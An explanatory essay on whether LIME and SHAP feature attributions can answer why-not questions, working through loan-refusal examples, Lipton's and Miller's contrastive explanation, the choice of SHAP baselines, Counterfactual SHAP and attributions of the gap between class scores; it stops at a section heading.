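# Whether LIME and SHAP can explain why a model did not decide otherwise

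## Why-questions, why-not questions, and how LIME and SHAP score features

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each gives every input feature (an income, a word in a text, a patch of an image) one number for its contribution to that prediction. Researchers call this approach feature attribution, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a review of ways to compute it, describes it as extremely popular.

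Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications, and the bank lends to anyone whose score reaches a threshold. An applicant who falls short asks, "Why was I not approved?" If the bank runs SHAP or LIME, it can give the applicant a list of features with a number beside each. Researchers disagree about whether this list answers the question. Some say it does, some say only a change that would have flipped the decision answers it, and others would give the applicant both.

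The applicant is asking about the bank's decision, which is a discrete action. LIME and SHAP usually explain the model's numerical score, and normally don't explain the threshold that turns that score into a decision.

### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), starts from the causal view that to explain an event is to give its cause. But every event has many causes, and most of them explain nothing to the person asking. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A local peasant may attribute it to the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may blame the government for not storing food. Both are right about the causes, but the peasant is asking why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official is asking why India had one when other countries did not.

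Questions like these have the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact, the outcome that occurred, and Q is the foil, the alternative that the questioner compares it with. Since Q did not occur, this is also a why-not question. In the applicant's case, the fact is the refusal and the foil is approval. The question "why was I not approved?" mentions only the foil.

*Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) quotes Lipton's Difference Condition from his 1990 paper. Under this condition, a good answer names something that helped to cause P and that has no counterpart, or "corresponding event", in the history of the case where Q failed to occur. In Lipton's stock example, Smith contracts paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill if Jones never had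 syphilis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it no longer explains the contrast.

The condition is stricter than David Lewis's rival account because it requires an actual difference between the two cases. Lewis asked only for a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. For example, he explained his visit to Monash University instead of Oxford by Monash's invitation. Lipton replies that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would not explain why he went to Monash instead of Oxford.

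This works well for Smith and Jones because both men have medical histories to inspect. A refused loan is harder because there is only one application and the approval never happened. The "corresponding event" therefore has to come from an imagined history, and a great many imagined applications would have succeeded. Lipton admits that his model works smoothly only with two actual instances. He also leaves open what to do when the fact and the foil differ in several ways, as is normal for a model with dozens of inputs.

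A decision with only two outcomes adds a complication, because approval is then just the absence of refusal. Lipton calls "why P rather than not-P?" a global contrast and amends his rule for it. According to Lavelle and colleagues, the amended rule is to cite the event that is present in the history of P and missing from the largest number of histories incompatible with P. In lending, this would be whichever feature of the refused application is rarest among successful applications. That is a reasonable answer, but it is only one of several, and the applicant could not learn from it what would have been enough for approval.

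Lipton's vocabulary reached computer science largely through Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its first finding is that people ask for explanations relative to a foil, usually what they had expected to happen, and often leave the foil unsaid. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean why she didn't leave it shut, why she didn't open the window instead, or why Michael didn't open it. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. A loan applicant's unstated foil might likewise be approval, a smaller loan, or the treatment that a colleague with the same salary received.

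Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification Miller adopts, do not accept that every why-question has a hidden foil. They hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity, and that the answer then requires the whole causal chain. They say people ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. A refused applicant is almost certainly in that position.

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Tim Miller (2018) separates two kinds of contrast that are easy to confuse. An alternative question compares two outcomes for a single case, such as "Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?", and its foil is hypothetical. A congruent question compares two cases that both happened, such as "Why did the bank refuse me but approve my neighbour?" Anyone with access to both applications can list where they differ. The alternative question involves only one existing application,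 so somebody has to supply a second for comparison.

Miller's formal account of the alternative question (why one outcome occurred rather than another) shows that a contrastive answer leaves out causes the two outcomes share. He imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their features and asks why it labelled one a bee rather than a fly. Under his definition, the answer consists of pairs, each matching a feature value that helped cause the actual label with a different value of the same feature that would help cause the other label. The two pairs here are a stinger versus no stinger and four wings versus two. Having six legs also helped cause the label "bee", but flies have six too, so the answer omits legs. By the same reasoning, an attribution that highlights a crow's beak, feathers and feet poorly explains why the program did not label the bird a magpie. Miller classes LIME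 as a tool for causal attribution, the extraction of causes, which he regards as an important part of explanation but not all of it.

The foil matters even when nobody mentions it. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) give the example of a decision to hire someone. The person had to apply to be hired, but applying doesn't explain why they were hired rather than rejected, because a rejected candidate would also have applied. If the foil is instead another candidate with the same degree, the degree doesn't explain the decision either. They also warn that readers given an explanation without a stated foil tend to assume one, which may differ from the one the explanation uses.

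### What designers said about the tools

*Questioning the AI*, by Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller (2020), offers some evidence that this is a practical problem. The researchers interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different AI products. Each went through a set of cards listing questions that users might ask of an AI system and said which ones came up. Questions about individual predictions came up for every product and often ranked at the top. Users tended to raise them after a surprising result, which is when one would expect them to have a foil in mind.

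According to the researchers' summary, the designers complained that the available techniques explained "why" but not "why not". One had tried LIME on a product that predicted clothing sales. LIME would attribute an item's poor sales forecast to its boot cut, leaving the designer to wonder whether a skinny cut would have changed the forecast. Another, who worked with text, said that highlighting the keywords behind a prediction did not explain why the system had made an error.

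Liao and colleagues also made a table of explanation methods, sorted by the types of question each can answer. Local feature importance, the category that includes LIME and SHAP, appears only under "why". Methods that find features whose change would alter the prediction appear under "why", "why not" and "how to be that". The researchers devised this classification themselves and four other experts reviewed it, so it is weaker evidence than the complaints.

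The interviews have clear limits. All 20 people interviewed worked for one company and were reporting second-hand what users want. "Why" and "why not" shared a card, so the high ranking applies to the pair, and we can't tell how much of the demand was for "why not". The designers recalled only three questions from actual users about what would have to change for a different result, and did not rank them highly. Liao and colleagues suggest that people may not ask for a kind of explanation they have never seen, which is plausible, but the interviews aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

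### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Even if a model is complex overall, a much simpler model might imitate it well close to any one input. LIME fits such a simple model, called a local surrogate, and presents its coefficients as the explanation. It does not need access to the original model's internals.

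1. Perturb the input. LIME first describes it as a row of ones, one for each word or image patch. It then makes many altered copies by switching randomly chosen ones to zero, which deletes the word or greys out the patch.
2. Query the model. LIME turns each altered row back into a real text or image, feeds it to the model and records the output.
3. Weight each copy by its proximity to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between copy and original and σ sets how quickly the influence of distant copies fades.
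4. Fit a sparse linear model to the recorded outputs. "Sparse" means that at most K features get a coefficient other than zero. LIME picks the K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then finds their coefficients by least squares.

The quantity that the fit makes as small as possible is the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

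where f is the original model, g the linear surrogate, z an altered copy, z′ its row of ones and zeros, and π the proximity weight. In the flu example that Ribeiro and colleagues use, a patient's sneezing and headache come out with positive coefficients for the prediction "flu", and the absence of fatigue with a negative one. If the model chooses among several classes, LIME explains the output for each class separately.

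"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no short linear formula that describes it faithfully. The paper proposes measuring how well the formula fits the model's outputs on the altered copies of the input and showing the user the result.

Loan applications are tables of numbers, and there is no obvious way to "delete" an income, so LIME's version for tabular data groups values into bins. By default, according to LIME's documentation, it divides each continuous feature into quartiles, four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training data. A one in the row then means that the altered copy falls in the same range as the applicant for that feature, and a zero means that it falls in a different range.

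Binning changes what the coefficients mean. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME, points out that binning loses the obvious link with the model's gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in an input. A coefficient on income describes roughly the effect of being in the applicant's income range rather than one of the other three, not the effect per dollar. A pay rise that leaves the applicant in the same range has no effect in the surrogate.

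Binning also affects how local the explanation is. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) observes that cutting the data into bins before sampling spreads the copies over the whole data set, which makes the neighbourhood more global than local and leaves the proximity weights to compensate. Before it can query the model, LIME must then turn each bin back into a number by drawing a random value from within it, which adds another source of chance variation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) mentions two other packages that handle binning differently. localModel cuts new bins for each case, and iml does not bin at all. Two banks that both use LIME could therefore give the same applicant different kinds of number.

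### How SHAP works

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on cooperative game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley showed how to divide a joint payoff among players who contribute unequally and whose contributions depend on who else is playing. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

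To apply Shapley's solution, we need to know the payoff when only some of the players take part. For a model, this payoff is its output when only some features are known. The value function, written v(S), gives that output for a set S of known features. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as an expectation, the model's average output over all inputs that match the applicant on the features in S.

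That average is hard to estimate, so a common shortcut assumes the features are independent. It keeps the applicant's values for the known features, fills in the absent ones from a baseline, and averages the results. The baseline is an input or set of inputs chosen for this purpose, such as a sample of past applicants. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the shortcut and the original definition give the same result only when the features are independent. Income and credit history seldom are, so filling in from a baseline can pair a low income with a credit record that hardly anyone on a low income has. The model's output for that odd combination then goes into the explanation.

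Once v is fixed, the Shapley value of feature i among d features is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all features. The bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features already in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all d features arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is a feature's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the features can arrive.

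The order in which features are added matters when they interact. Sarpong and Commey give a minimal example, a model that multiplies two inputs, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0 for each. Adding the first input leaves the output at 0 because the other input is still 0, and adding the second raises it to 1. Each input comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets a score of ½.

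Those two halves add up to 1, the whole rise in output. In any order of arrival, the successive changes start from the output with no features known and end at the output with all of them known, so SHAP values always sum to f(x), the model's output for this input, minus the average output over the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that combine it with two other requirements: an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are.

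The uniqueness proof for SHAP values applies only after a value function has been chosen, and it does not help choose one. Changing the baseline changes the value function, so the same model and applicant get different SHAP values.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires v for all 2 to the power d possible sets of features, which is more than a million sets for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed an approximation called Kernel SHAP. Like LIME, it switches features on and off, queries the model and fits a weighted linear regression. The only important difference is in the weights. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, a choice that Lundberg and Lee describe as heuristic. Kernel SHAP uses a formula that makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values, which gives the most weight to copies with almost all features present or almost all absent. LIME's weights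 do not guarantee that its coefficients sum to any particular value.

### One refusal, two sets of numbers

A small example makes the difference visible. Suppose the bank's model computes

score = 2 · income + history − 3 · missed payments

and the bank approves anyone who scores 8 or more. Income and history are in convenient units, and the model is simple enough to check by hand. The applicant has an income of 3, a history of 2 and one missed payment, which gives 6 + 2 − 3 = 5. The average person has an income of 5, a history of 6 and also one missed payment, which gives 10 + 6 − 3 = 13.

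For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the long Shapley formula shrinks to one multiplication: the feature's weight times the distance between the applicant's value and the average value. Income gets 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. History gets 1 × (2 − 6) = −4. Missed payments get −3 × (1 − 1) = 0. The total is −8, exactly the distance from 13 down to 5. (Their paper prints the starting value for this case as the model's constant term. For the sum to come out right it has to be the average output, here 13.)

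This example uses the simplest version of LIME, which works on raw features without bins and doesn't limit how many get a coefficient. Because the model is linear, LIME's linear surrogate recovers it exactly, with slopes of 2, 1 and −3, whichever copies LIME draws. Default LIME bins features by quartile, so it would give different numbers that depend on where the quartile cuts fall.

| Feature | Applicant | Average person | SHAP value | Surrogate slope | Change that is enough on its own |
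|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 5 | −4 | 2 | up by 1.5 |
| History | 2 | 6 | −4 | 1 | up by 3 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | down by 1 |

Missed payments have a SHAP value of 0, but without the one missed payment the applicant would have scored 8 and got the loan. An applicant who reads the SHAP column as a list of reasons for the refusal would conclude that the missed payment did not contribute.

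The arithmetic is correct. The applicant has missed as many payments as the average person, so missed payments account for none of the eight points between them. But the applicant asked about the three more points needed for approval. The SHAP calculation doesn't use the approval threshold of 8, so moving the threshold to 6 or 12 would leave every SHAP value the same.

The surrogate's slopes rank missed payments first, at three points each, which is the more useful hint in this example. The slopes also leave out the threshold. To work out the last column of the table from them, the applicant would need to know the current score and the threshold, and would have to trust that the slopes stay the same between the two. They do here because the model is linear, but few models in actual use are.

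Each entry in the last column is a counterfactual explanation, which is a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision and has no unnecessary parts. "One missed payment fewer" qualifies, but adding "and a higher income" would disqualify it because the rise in income is unnecessary. A single refusal can have many counterfactual explanations, including some that combine changes to different inputs, such as one more unit of income and one more of history, and logicians have exactly defined the set of all of them.

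Recourse is a person's ability to get a better outcome by changing their own features. It is narrower than the last column suggests, because the applicant may be able to earn more but can't go back and make a payment on time.

Contesting a decision means challenging it as mistaken, unlawful or unjustified, and asking for a review. The past matters here. If the missed payment is a clerical error, correcting the record raises the score to 8, and the applicant has good grounds to ask the bank to reconsider.

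## The view that SHAP already answers a contrastive question, set by its baseline

In the loan example, the SHAP values account for the eight points between the applicant's score and the average score. They therefore answer the question "why did this application score 5 rather than 13?", with 5 as the fact and 13 as the foil. According to this view, SHAP already gives contrastive explanations, and if they seem unhelpful, it is because nobody chose the foil with the applicant's question in mind.

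Even critics of SHAP accept that its values are contrastive. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe them as a set of answers to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the model's average output. The average is only one possible foil. If a single reference input r takes its place as the baseline, the values sum to f(x) − f(r) and answer "why f(x) rather than f(r)?" (With several output classes, a foil can also come from the output side, as the score of a different class.)

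### Matching the references to the question

Merrick and Taly (2019) base a method on this idea in *The Explanation Game*. The method is built from "single-reference games", each a Shapley calculation in which one reference r supplies the values of all absent features.

A baseline normally contains many references. Merrick and Taly prove that the attributions against a whole distribution D of references are the average of the attributions against each one:

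$$\phi(x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\,[\phi(x, r)]$$

This holds because the payoff against the distribution is the average of the single-reference payoffs, and the Shapley values of an average of games are the average of their Shapley values. So any baseline of this kind is a weighted collection of one-to-one comparisons, and choosing a baseline means choosing which comparisons to count.

The result doesn't apply to SHAP as Lundberg and Lee first defined it, which averages over inputs that match the known features. Merrick and Taly show the difference with a toy model that recommends job applicants to a moving company if they are male, regardless of whether they lift well. In the toy data every good lifter is male, so knowing that someone lifts well reveals his sex. For a man who lifts well, the original definition gives both features 0.05. Kernel SHAP fills in absent features from the data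 as a whole, which gives sex 0.10 and lifting 0, and only these two values are averages of comparisons with particular people.

Merrick and Taly draw their guidance on choosing references from cognitive psychology, including Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory (1986), which holds that people judge an event against alternatives the event itself brings to mind, rather than against expectations worked out in advance. Merrick and Taly conclude that the right references depend on the context and on who is asking. If grading software gives a student's work a B+, they would compare it with the submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions. A background data set that a developer fixed before anyone asked a question fits this account poorly.

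Their procedure, "formulate, approximate, explain", begins with a contrastive question that fixes the set of references. They then sample references from that set and compute Shapley values against each. Finally, they check that the average does not hide anything important and summarise the results with a measure of uncertainty.

They tried this on a model of loan defaults trained on data from Lending Club, an online lender. The model had given a high-income borrower a risk score of 0.28, which they treated as a rejection. When the borrower was compared with all applications, the number of recently opened accounts got an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all got 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applications only, recent accounts still had the largest attribution, at 0.11, but the other three rose to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The shifts are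 small and come from one borrower, but three features that had seemed irrelevant to the rejection now contributed to it.

### The loan example with an approved applicant as the baseline

Suppose the applicant asks to be compared with somebody the bank barely approved, who has an income of 3, a history of 2 and no missed payments. That person scores 6 + 2 − 0 = 8, exactly the threshold. Because the model is linear, each SHAP value is again the feature's weight times the difference between the two people, which gives 0 for income, 0 for history and −3 for missed payments. Missed payments had a value of 0 against the average person and now account for the whole difference in score.

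The threshold also affects the explanation, but only through the choice of reference. The SHAP values sum to −3 because the applicant scored 3 points below the threshold.

Using a real approved applicant as the baseline also supplies the second history that Lipton's Difference Condition needs. The rejected applicant's question then becomes what Miller calls a congruent one, about two actual cases. But the rejected applicant may not care about that particular person, and using a different approved applicant as the baseline gives a different answer.

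| Reference (income, history, missed payments) | Reference's score | Income | History | Missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person (5, 6, 1) | 13 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −8 |
| Just approved (3, 2, 0) | 8 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Just approved (4.5, 2, 1) | 8 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Just approved (3, 5, 1) | 8 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| The three just-approved people together | 8 on average | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
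| Easily approved (6, 8, 0) | 20 | −6 | −6 | −3 | −15 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row. When the baseline is one of the three people who only just qualified, SHAP attributes the whole difference in the model's output to one feature, and that feature is different for each person. If the bank uses all three people as its baseline, each feature gets −1. The applicant might then think that all three features need to improve, when a large enough improvement in any one of them would have secured the loan.

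### Counterfactual SHAP

Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, automate the choice of baseline. They object that the usual baselines are the same for every applicant. If the baseline is the whole training set, a rejected applicant is compared partly with other people the model rejected. Using only people the model accepted avoids this, but those people may have little in common with the applicant. For example, someone with new accounts and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with homeowners whose accounts are much older.

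Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, builds a new baseline for each applicant.

1. Find the 100 cases in the training data that are closest to the applicant among those that got the other prediction. To measure closeness, the method converts each feature to a quantile, its position from 0 to 1 among the training values, and adds up the differences.
2. Compute Shapley values with these 100 cases as the baseline.
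3. Give each feature a direction, which Albini and colleagues call its derived trend. The trend is "up" if the average value among the 100 cases is higher than the applicant's, and "down" if it is lower.

The third step is needed because a SHAP value gives the size of a feature's contribution but not whether the applicant should raise or lower the feature. If the three just-approved people in the table replaced the 100 neighbours, the applicant would get −1 for every feature, with "up" for income and history and "down" for missed payments.

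Albini and colleagues tested Counterfactual SHAP on two credit data sets, one of home-equity credit lines (HELOC) and one of Lending Club loans, and on a data set of wine ratings. They used simulated recipients instead of people. Each recipient could change only the few features that the explanation ranked as counting most against them, and moved those features in the suggested direction, dividing the effort among them at random, until the prediction flipped. The researchers measured effort as the total shift in quantiles. They then took the percentage of rejected cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a flip with less effort than a rival baseline did, and subtracted the percentage in which it took more.

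They report that their method beats the fixed baselines on all three data sets. Their detailed results are more mixed against the strongest competing baseline, which is drawn from all the training cases with the other prediction.

| Features the recipient may change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | −1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Lending Club | −7.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
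| Wine quality | 7.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |

When applicants could change only the top-ranked feature, Counterfactual SHAP did worse on both credit data sets. When they could change more features, it did better, usually by a modest margin. A score of 6.4 means that, out of 100 applicants, the number it did better for exceeded the number it did worse for by about six.

The score also depends on the number of neighbours, and the best number lay between 10 and 100, depending on the data. With one neighbour, the score on HELOC fell to −31.7 when recipients could change five features. With 1,000 neighbours, the score on the wine data fell to −37.0. Albini and colleagues reason that too few neighbours describe the model's decision boundary badly, and that too many make the explanation less specific to the applicant.

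In this comparison, Counterfactual SHAP used directions tailored to each applicant, while the other methods used a single set for everyone, taken from correlations in the training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the directions rather than the baseline. The recipients were also simulated, so we can't tell from the results whether real applicants would understand the explanations or act on them in this way.

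The nearest accepted cases may also lie well beyond the threshold, and then the values sum to more than the applicant's shortfall. Albini and colleagues tried moving each neighbour in a straight line towards the applicant until it reached the decision boundary. This brought the baseline's average output very close to the threshold but hardly changed the results.

Other researchers generate their references. The *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) lets the user specify a reference output, then searches for counterfactuals starting from slightly altered copies of the training cases whose outputs are closest to it. Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models*, do something similar for pictures of faces. In one case, their image generator altered five attributes of a face, and a classifier's "attractiveness" score fell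 from 0.73 to 0.12. The Shapley values attributed 0.34 of that drop to added baldness and 0.28 to looking older. The foil here is a picture the user can look at, which is an advantage over an average.

### What choosing the baseline can and cannot fix

Kumar and colleagues raise three objections to reading Shapley values as contrastive explanations. The first is that there may be no possible input for which the model outputs its average, so the foil may be something that nobody with a reasonable understanding of the situation would have expected. If a model outputs only 0 or 1, for example, an average of 0.7 matches no case. The loan applicant expected approval, which requires a score of 8, and had no particular reason to expect 13. This is a good objection to the default baseline, but choosing actual references fully answers it.

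Kumar and colleagues' second objection is that averaging mixes many contrasts together. A feature's marginal contribution to a set S answers the contrastive question of why the output with S and that feature differs from the output with S alone. A Shapley value averages these answers over every possible S. Kumar and colleagues doubt that this average is a sensible summary, because people treat some contrasts as more meaningful than others.

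They illustrate this with an example of Lipton's that Miller retells. A species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. To explain why one beetle has long wings when another doesn't, people prefer to cite the temperature, which was necessary, over either mutation, since the other mutation would have had the same effect. By our calculation, if a beetle has both mutations and grew up at the right temperature, and the reference is a beetle with neither mutation that grew up at the wrong temperature, SHAP gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6.

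Choosing a different reference helps only partly here. If the reference is a beetle with both mutations that grew up at the wrong temperature, SHAP gives the temperature the full 1, as Lipton would want. If the reference is a beetle with neither mutation that grew up at the right temperature, SHAP gives each mutation ½, even though removing either one alone would leave the wings long. The reference determines which two cases SHAP compares, but SHAP still averages over all the orders in which the features can change.

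Averaging over many references causes a similar problem, as Merrick and Taly themselves point out. One of their models predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a particular hour. Against the whole data set, the hour of the day got an average attribution of only 3, because positive and negative values nearly cancelled out. Yet in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, it had the largest attribution of any feature, ignoring sign. When they grouped the references by the attributions they produced, the hour got +140 against one group, whose average prediction was 28 rentals, and −247 against another, whose average was 375. They suggest checking the spread before relying on the average, or reporting each group separately.

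The third objection is the most serious for an applicant who wants to know what to do. Kumar and colleagues argue that a Shapley value does not correspond to a single action, even if the reference has the outcome the applicant wants. Changing one feature to the reference's value produces just one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages.

In the loan example this makes no difference, because the features don't interact. Suppose the bank multiplied income by history and approved anyone who scored at least 10. An applicant with 2 for each scores 4, and an approved reference with 4 for each scores 16. Raising income from 2 to 4 adds 4 points if history is 2, and 8 points if history is 4. The Shapley value averages the two, so income and history each get −6. Matching the reference's income would raise the applicant's score only to 8, so the bank would still refuse, although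 an applicant who is six points short might conclude from the −6 that it would be enough.

Kumar and colleagues also give an example with a single feature, in which the score is 2 − (x − 1)² and the average of x is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets a score of 2, and since the average score is 0, the feature's Shapley value is +2. This person might think that raising x further would raise the score, but 2 is already the maximum. The directions in Counterfactual SHAP are meant to prevent such mistakes, but they come from averages over the neighbours and do not guarantee the result of any one change. Mathematicians have also proved more general limits on what attributions reveal about changed inputs.

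### Who chooses the reference when a lender explains a refusal

Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose the references. A student can ask for a comparison with A− work, but a refused loan applicant cannot choose among applications they have not seen, so in practice the lender chooses the references.

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked at the American bank Wells Fargo, describe how a lender might explain why it declined an application. US law requires the lender to give its reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. In their method, the lender picks an approved reference point and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted default risk between the applicant and that point, normally on a log-odds scale. They write that "any reference point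 will work for our methodology". This is mathematically true, since the values add up whichever reference the lender picks, but it also means the arithmetic can't reveal a poor choice.

They discuss several options for the reference without choosing one. They report that it is commonly set at or near the highest values of the features, but they think a percentile such as the median would arguably be more reasonable. The loan example shows how the common practice can affect the ranking, since missed payments drop to last place when the reference is the easily approved person in the last row of the table. They consider the nearest point on the decision boundary the most favourable reference from the applicant's perspective, because it shows the smallest changes that would have been enough. But the bank only estimates that boundary from data, and a reference that differs for every applicant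 may be hard to explain to customers.

The choice of baseline can have large effects even when it is limited to applicants who only just passed. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and compared each declined applicant with 50 applicants who had only just passed. They first drew the 50 at random, then chose those most similar to the declined applicant, judged by how the model's decision trees sorted them. This change altered the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true one, while keeping the same references, altered it for only about 7%.

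The contributions changed most for an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Against the random references, delinquency contributed 1.87 to the difference in risk and revolving credit contributed −0.07. Against the similar references, who all had delinquencies too, delinquency contributed 0.61 and revolving credit 1.14. A notice based on the random references would have led with late payments, and one based on the similar references would have led with credit use. Both would have been correct, because they answer questions about how the applicant differs from different groups.

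The law does not settle the choice of baseline either. Sudjianto and Burakov report that the official material on Regulation B, the US rule on these notices, describes comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons with Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues found that the purpose and legal form of the notices justify some of the procedure's choices and leave others open, and that its mathematical properties do not settle the open ones. They also cite earlier warnings that this kind of latitude lets companies select explanations that are difficult to contest.

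An auditor may need a different baseline than an applicant does. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes comparing each job candidate with a member of the advantaged group, because the audit is meant to determine whether the decision would have differed for such a person. A comparison with the average candidate would not show this. The purpose of the audit therefore determines the baseline, and the employer does not get to choose it.

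A refused borrower has no auditor to choose the reference for them, so the lender should at least state which one it used. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report such assumptions alongside any attribution. In a refusal letter, this would take one clause, such as "compared with applicants who only just qualified and had similar payment histories". The applicant could then see which question the lender had answered and ask for a different comparison.

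## The view that attributions can explain why one class was chosen over another

A baseline is a foil chosen from the possible inputs. With many models, the foil can also be an output, because these models compute a separate score for each possible outcome. Someone who asks "why P rather than Q?" can then attribute the difference between the scores for P and Q to the features. Researchers who favour this approach think it answers the question better than attributing either score alone.

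The scores are usually logits, the raw numbers a neural network produces for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes.

### Attributing the gap between two outputs

For Shapley values, attributing the gap takes one subtraction. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences in the value function, so the values for a gap between two outputs are the values for one output minus the values for the other:

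$$\phi_i(f_P - f_Q) = \phi_i(f_P) - \phi_i(f_Q)$$

Suppose a bank's model uses income and debt to decide whether to deny a loan application, refer it to a person, or approve it. For one applicant, the logits are 2.0 for "deny", 1.5 for "refer" and 0 for "approve", so the bank denies the loan. The SHAP values might be as follows.

| Feature | Deny | Refer | Approve | Deny rather than refer | Deny rather than approve |
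|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Debt | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Income contributes most to "deny", but it contributes just as much to "refer", so it doesn't explain why the application was denied instead of being referred to a person, just as having six legs doesn't distinguish the bee from the fly in Miller's example. Debt remains, with 0.7. If the applicant had expected approval, income would again be the main reason.

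A badly chosen baseline is still a problem when the explanation names a rival outcome. The two values in the "deny rather than refer" column sum to 0.7, which is the lead of "deny" over "refer" for this applicant (0.5) minus its average lead across the baseline (−0.2). So the full question is why "deny" is 0.5 ahead for this applicant when it is 0.2 behind on average in the baseline.

The subtraction also works for LIME if both surrogates use the same altered copies, weights and features. But LIME normally picks its K features separately for each class, so a feature may have a coefficient for "deny" and none for "refer". Fitting one surrogate directly to the gap avoids this problem.

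*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives a simple argument for preferring the gap. If the weight of one feature in a linear model increases by the same amount for every class, all the logits shift equally, so the probabilities and the prediction stay the same, but the feature's attribution changes for every class. In the loan example, adding 5 to income's contribution to all three outcomes would make income appear to dominate the denial, although the model would treat every applicant as before. The differences between the columns would not change.

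Image classifiers show the same problem in practice. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a picture containing a zebra and an elephant. LRP passes a class's score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. The maps for "zebra" and "elephant" were almost identical, and each highlighted both animals. The paper's contrastive version of LRP highlighted only the zebra for "zebra".

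### Why a yes-or-no decision gains nothing

If a model can only approve or refuse, the probability of refusal is 1 minus the probability of approval. The constant 1 gets no attribution, because no feature affects it. Each feature's attribution for refusal is therefore its attribution for approval with the sign reversed, so subtracting the first from the second just doubles the second.

In the earlier yes-or-no loan example, missed payments would still get an attribution of 0 for "refused rather than approved". Many of the decisions people most want to contest are also yes-or-no, so building in a foil this way does not help with those decisions.

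Some two-class networks are a technical exception because they produce two logits instead of one score, and an attribution of either logit alone is incomplete. Wang and Wang show that the difference between the two logits plays the same role as the single logit of an ordinary yes-or-no model. The subtraction is necessary for these networks, but it only recovers what a single-score model would have given.

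### Class-contrastive back-propagation

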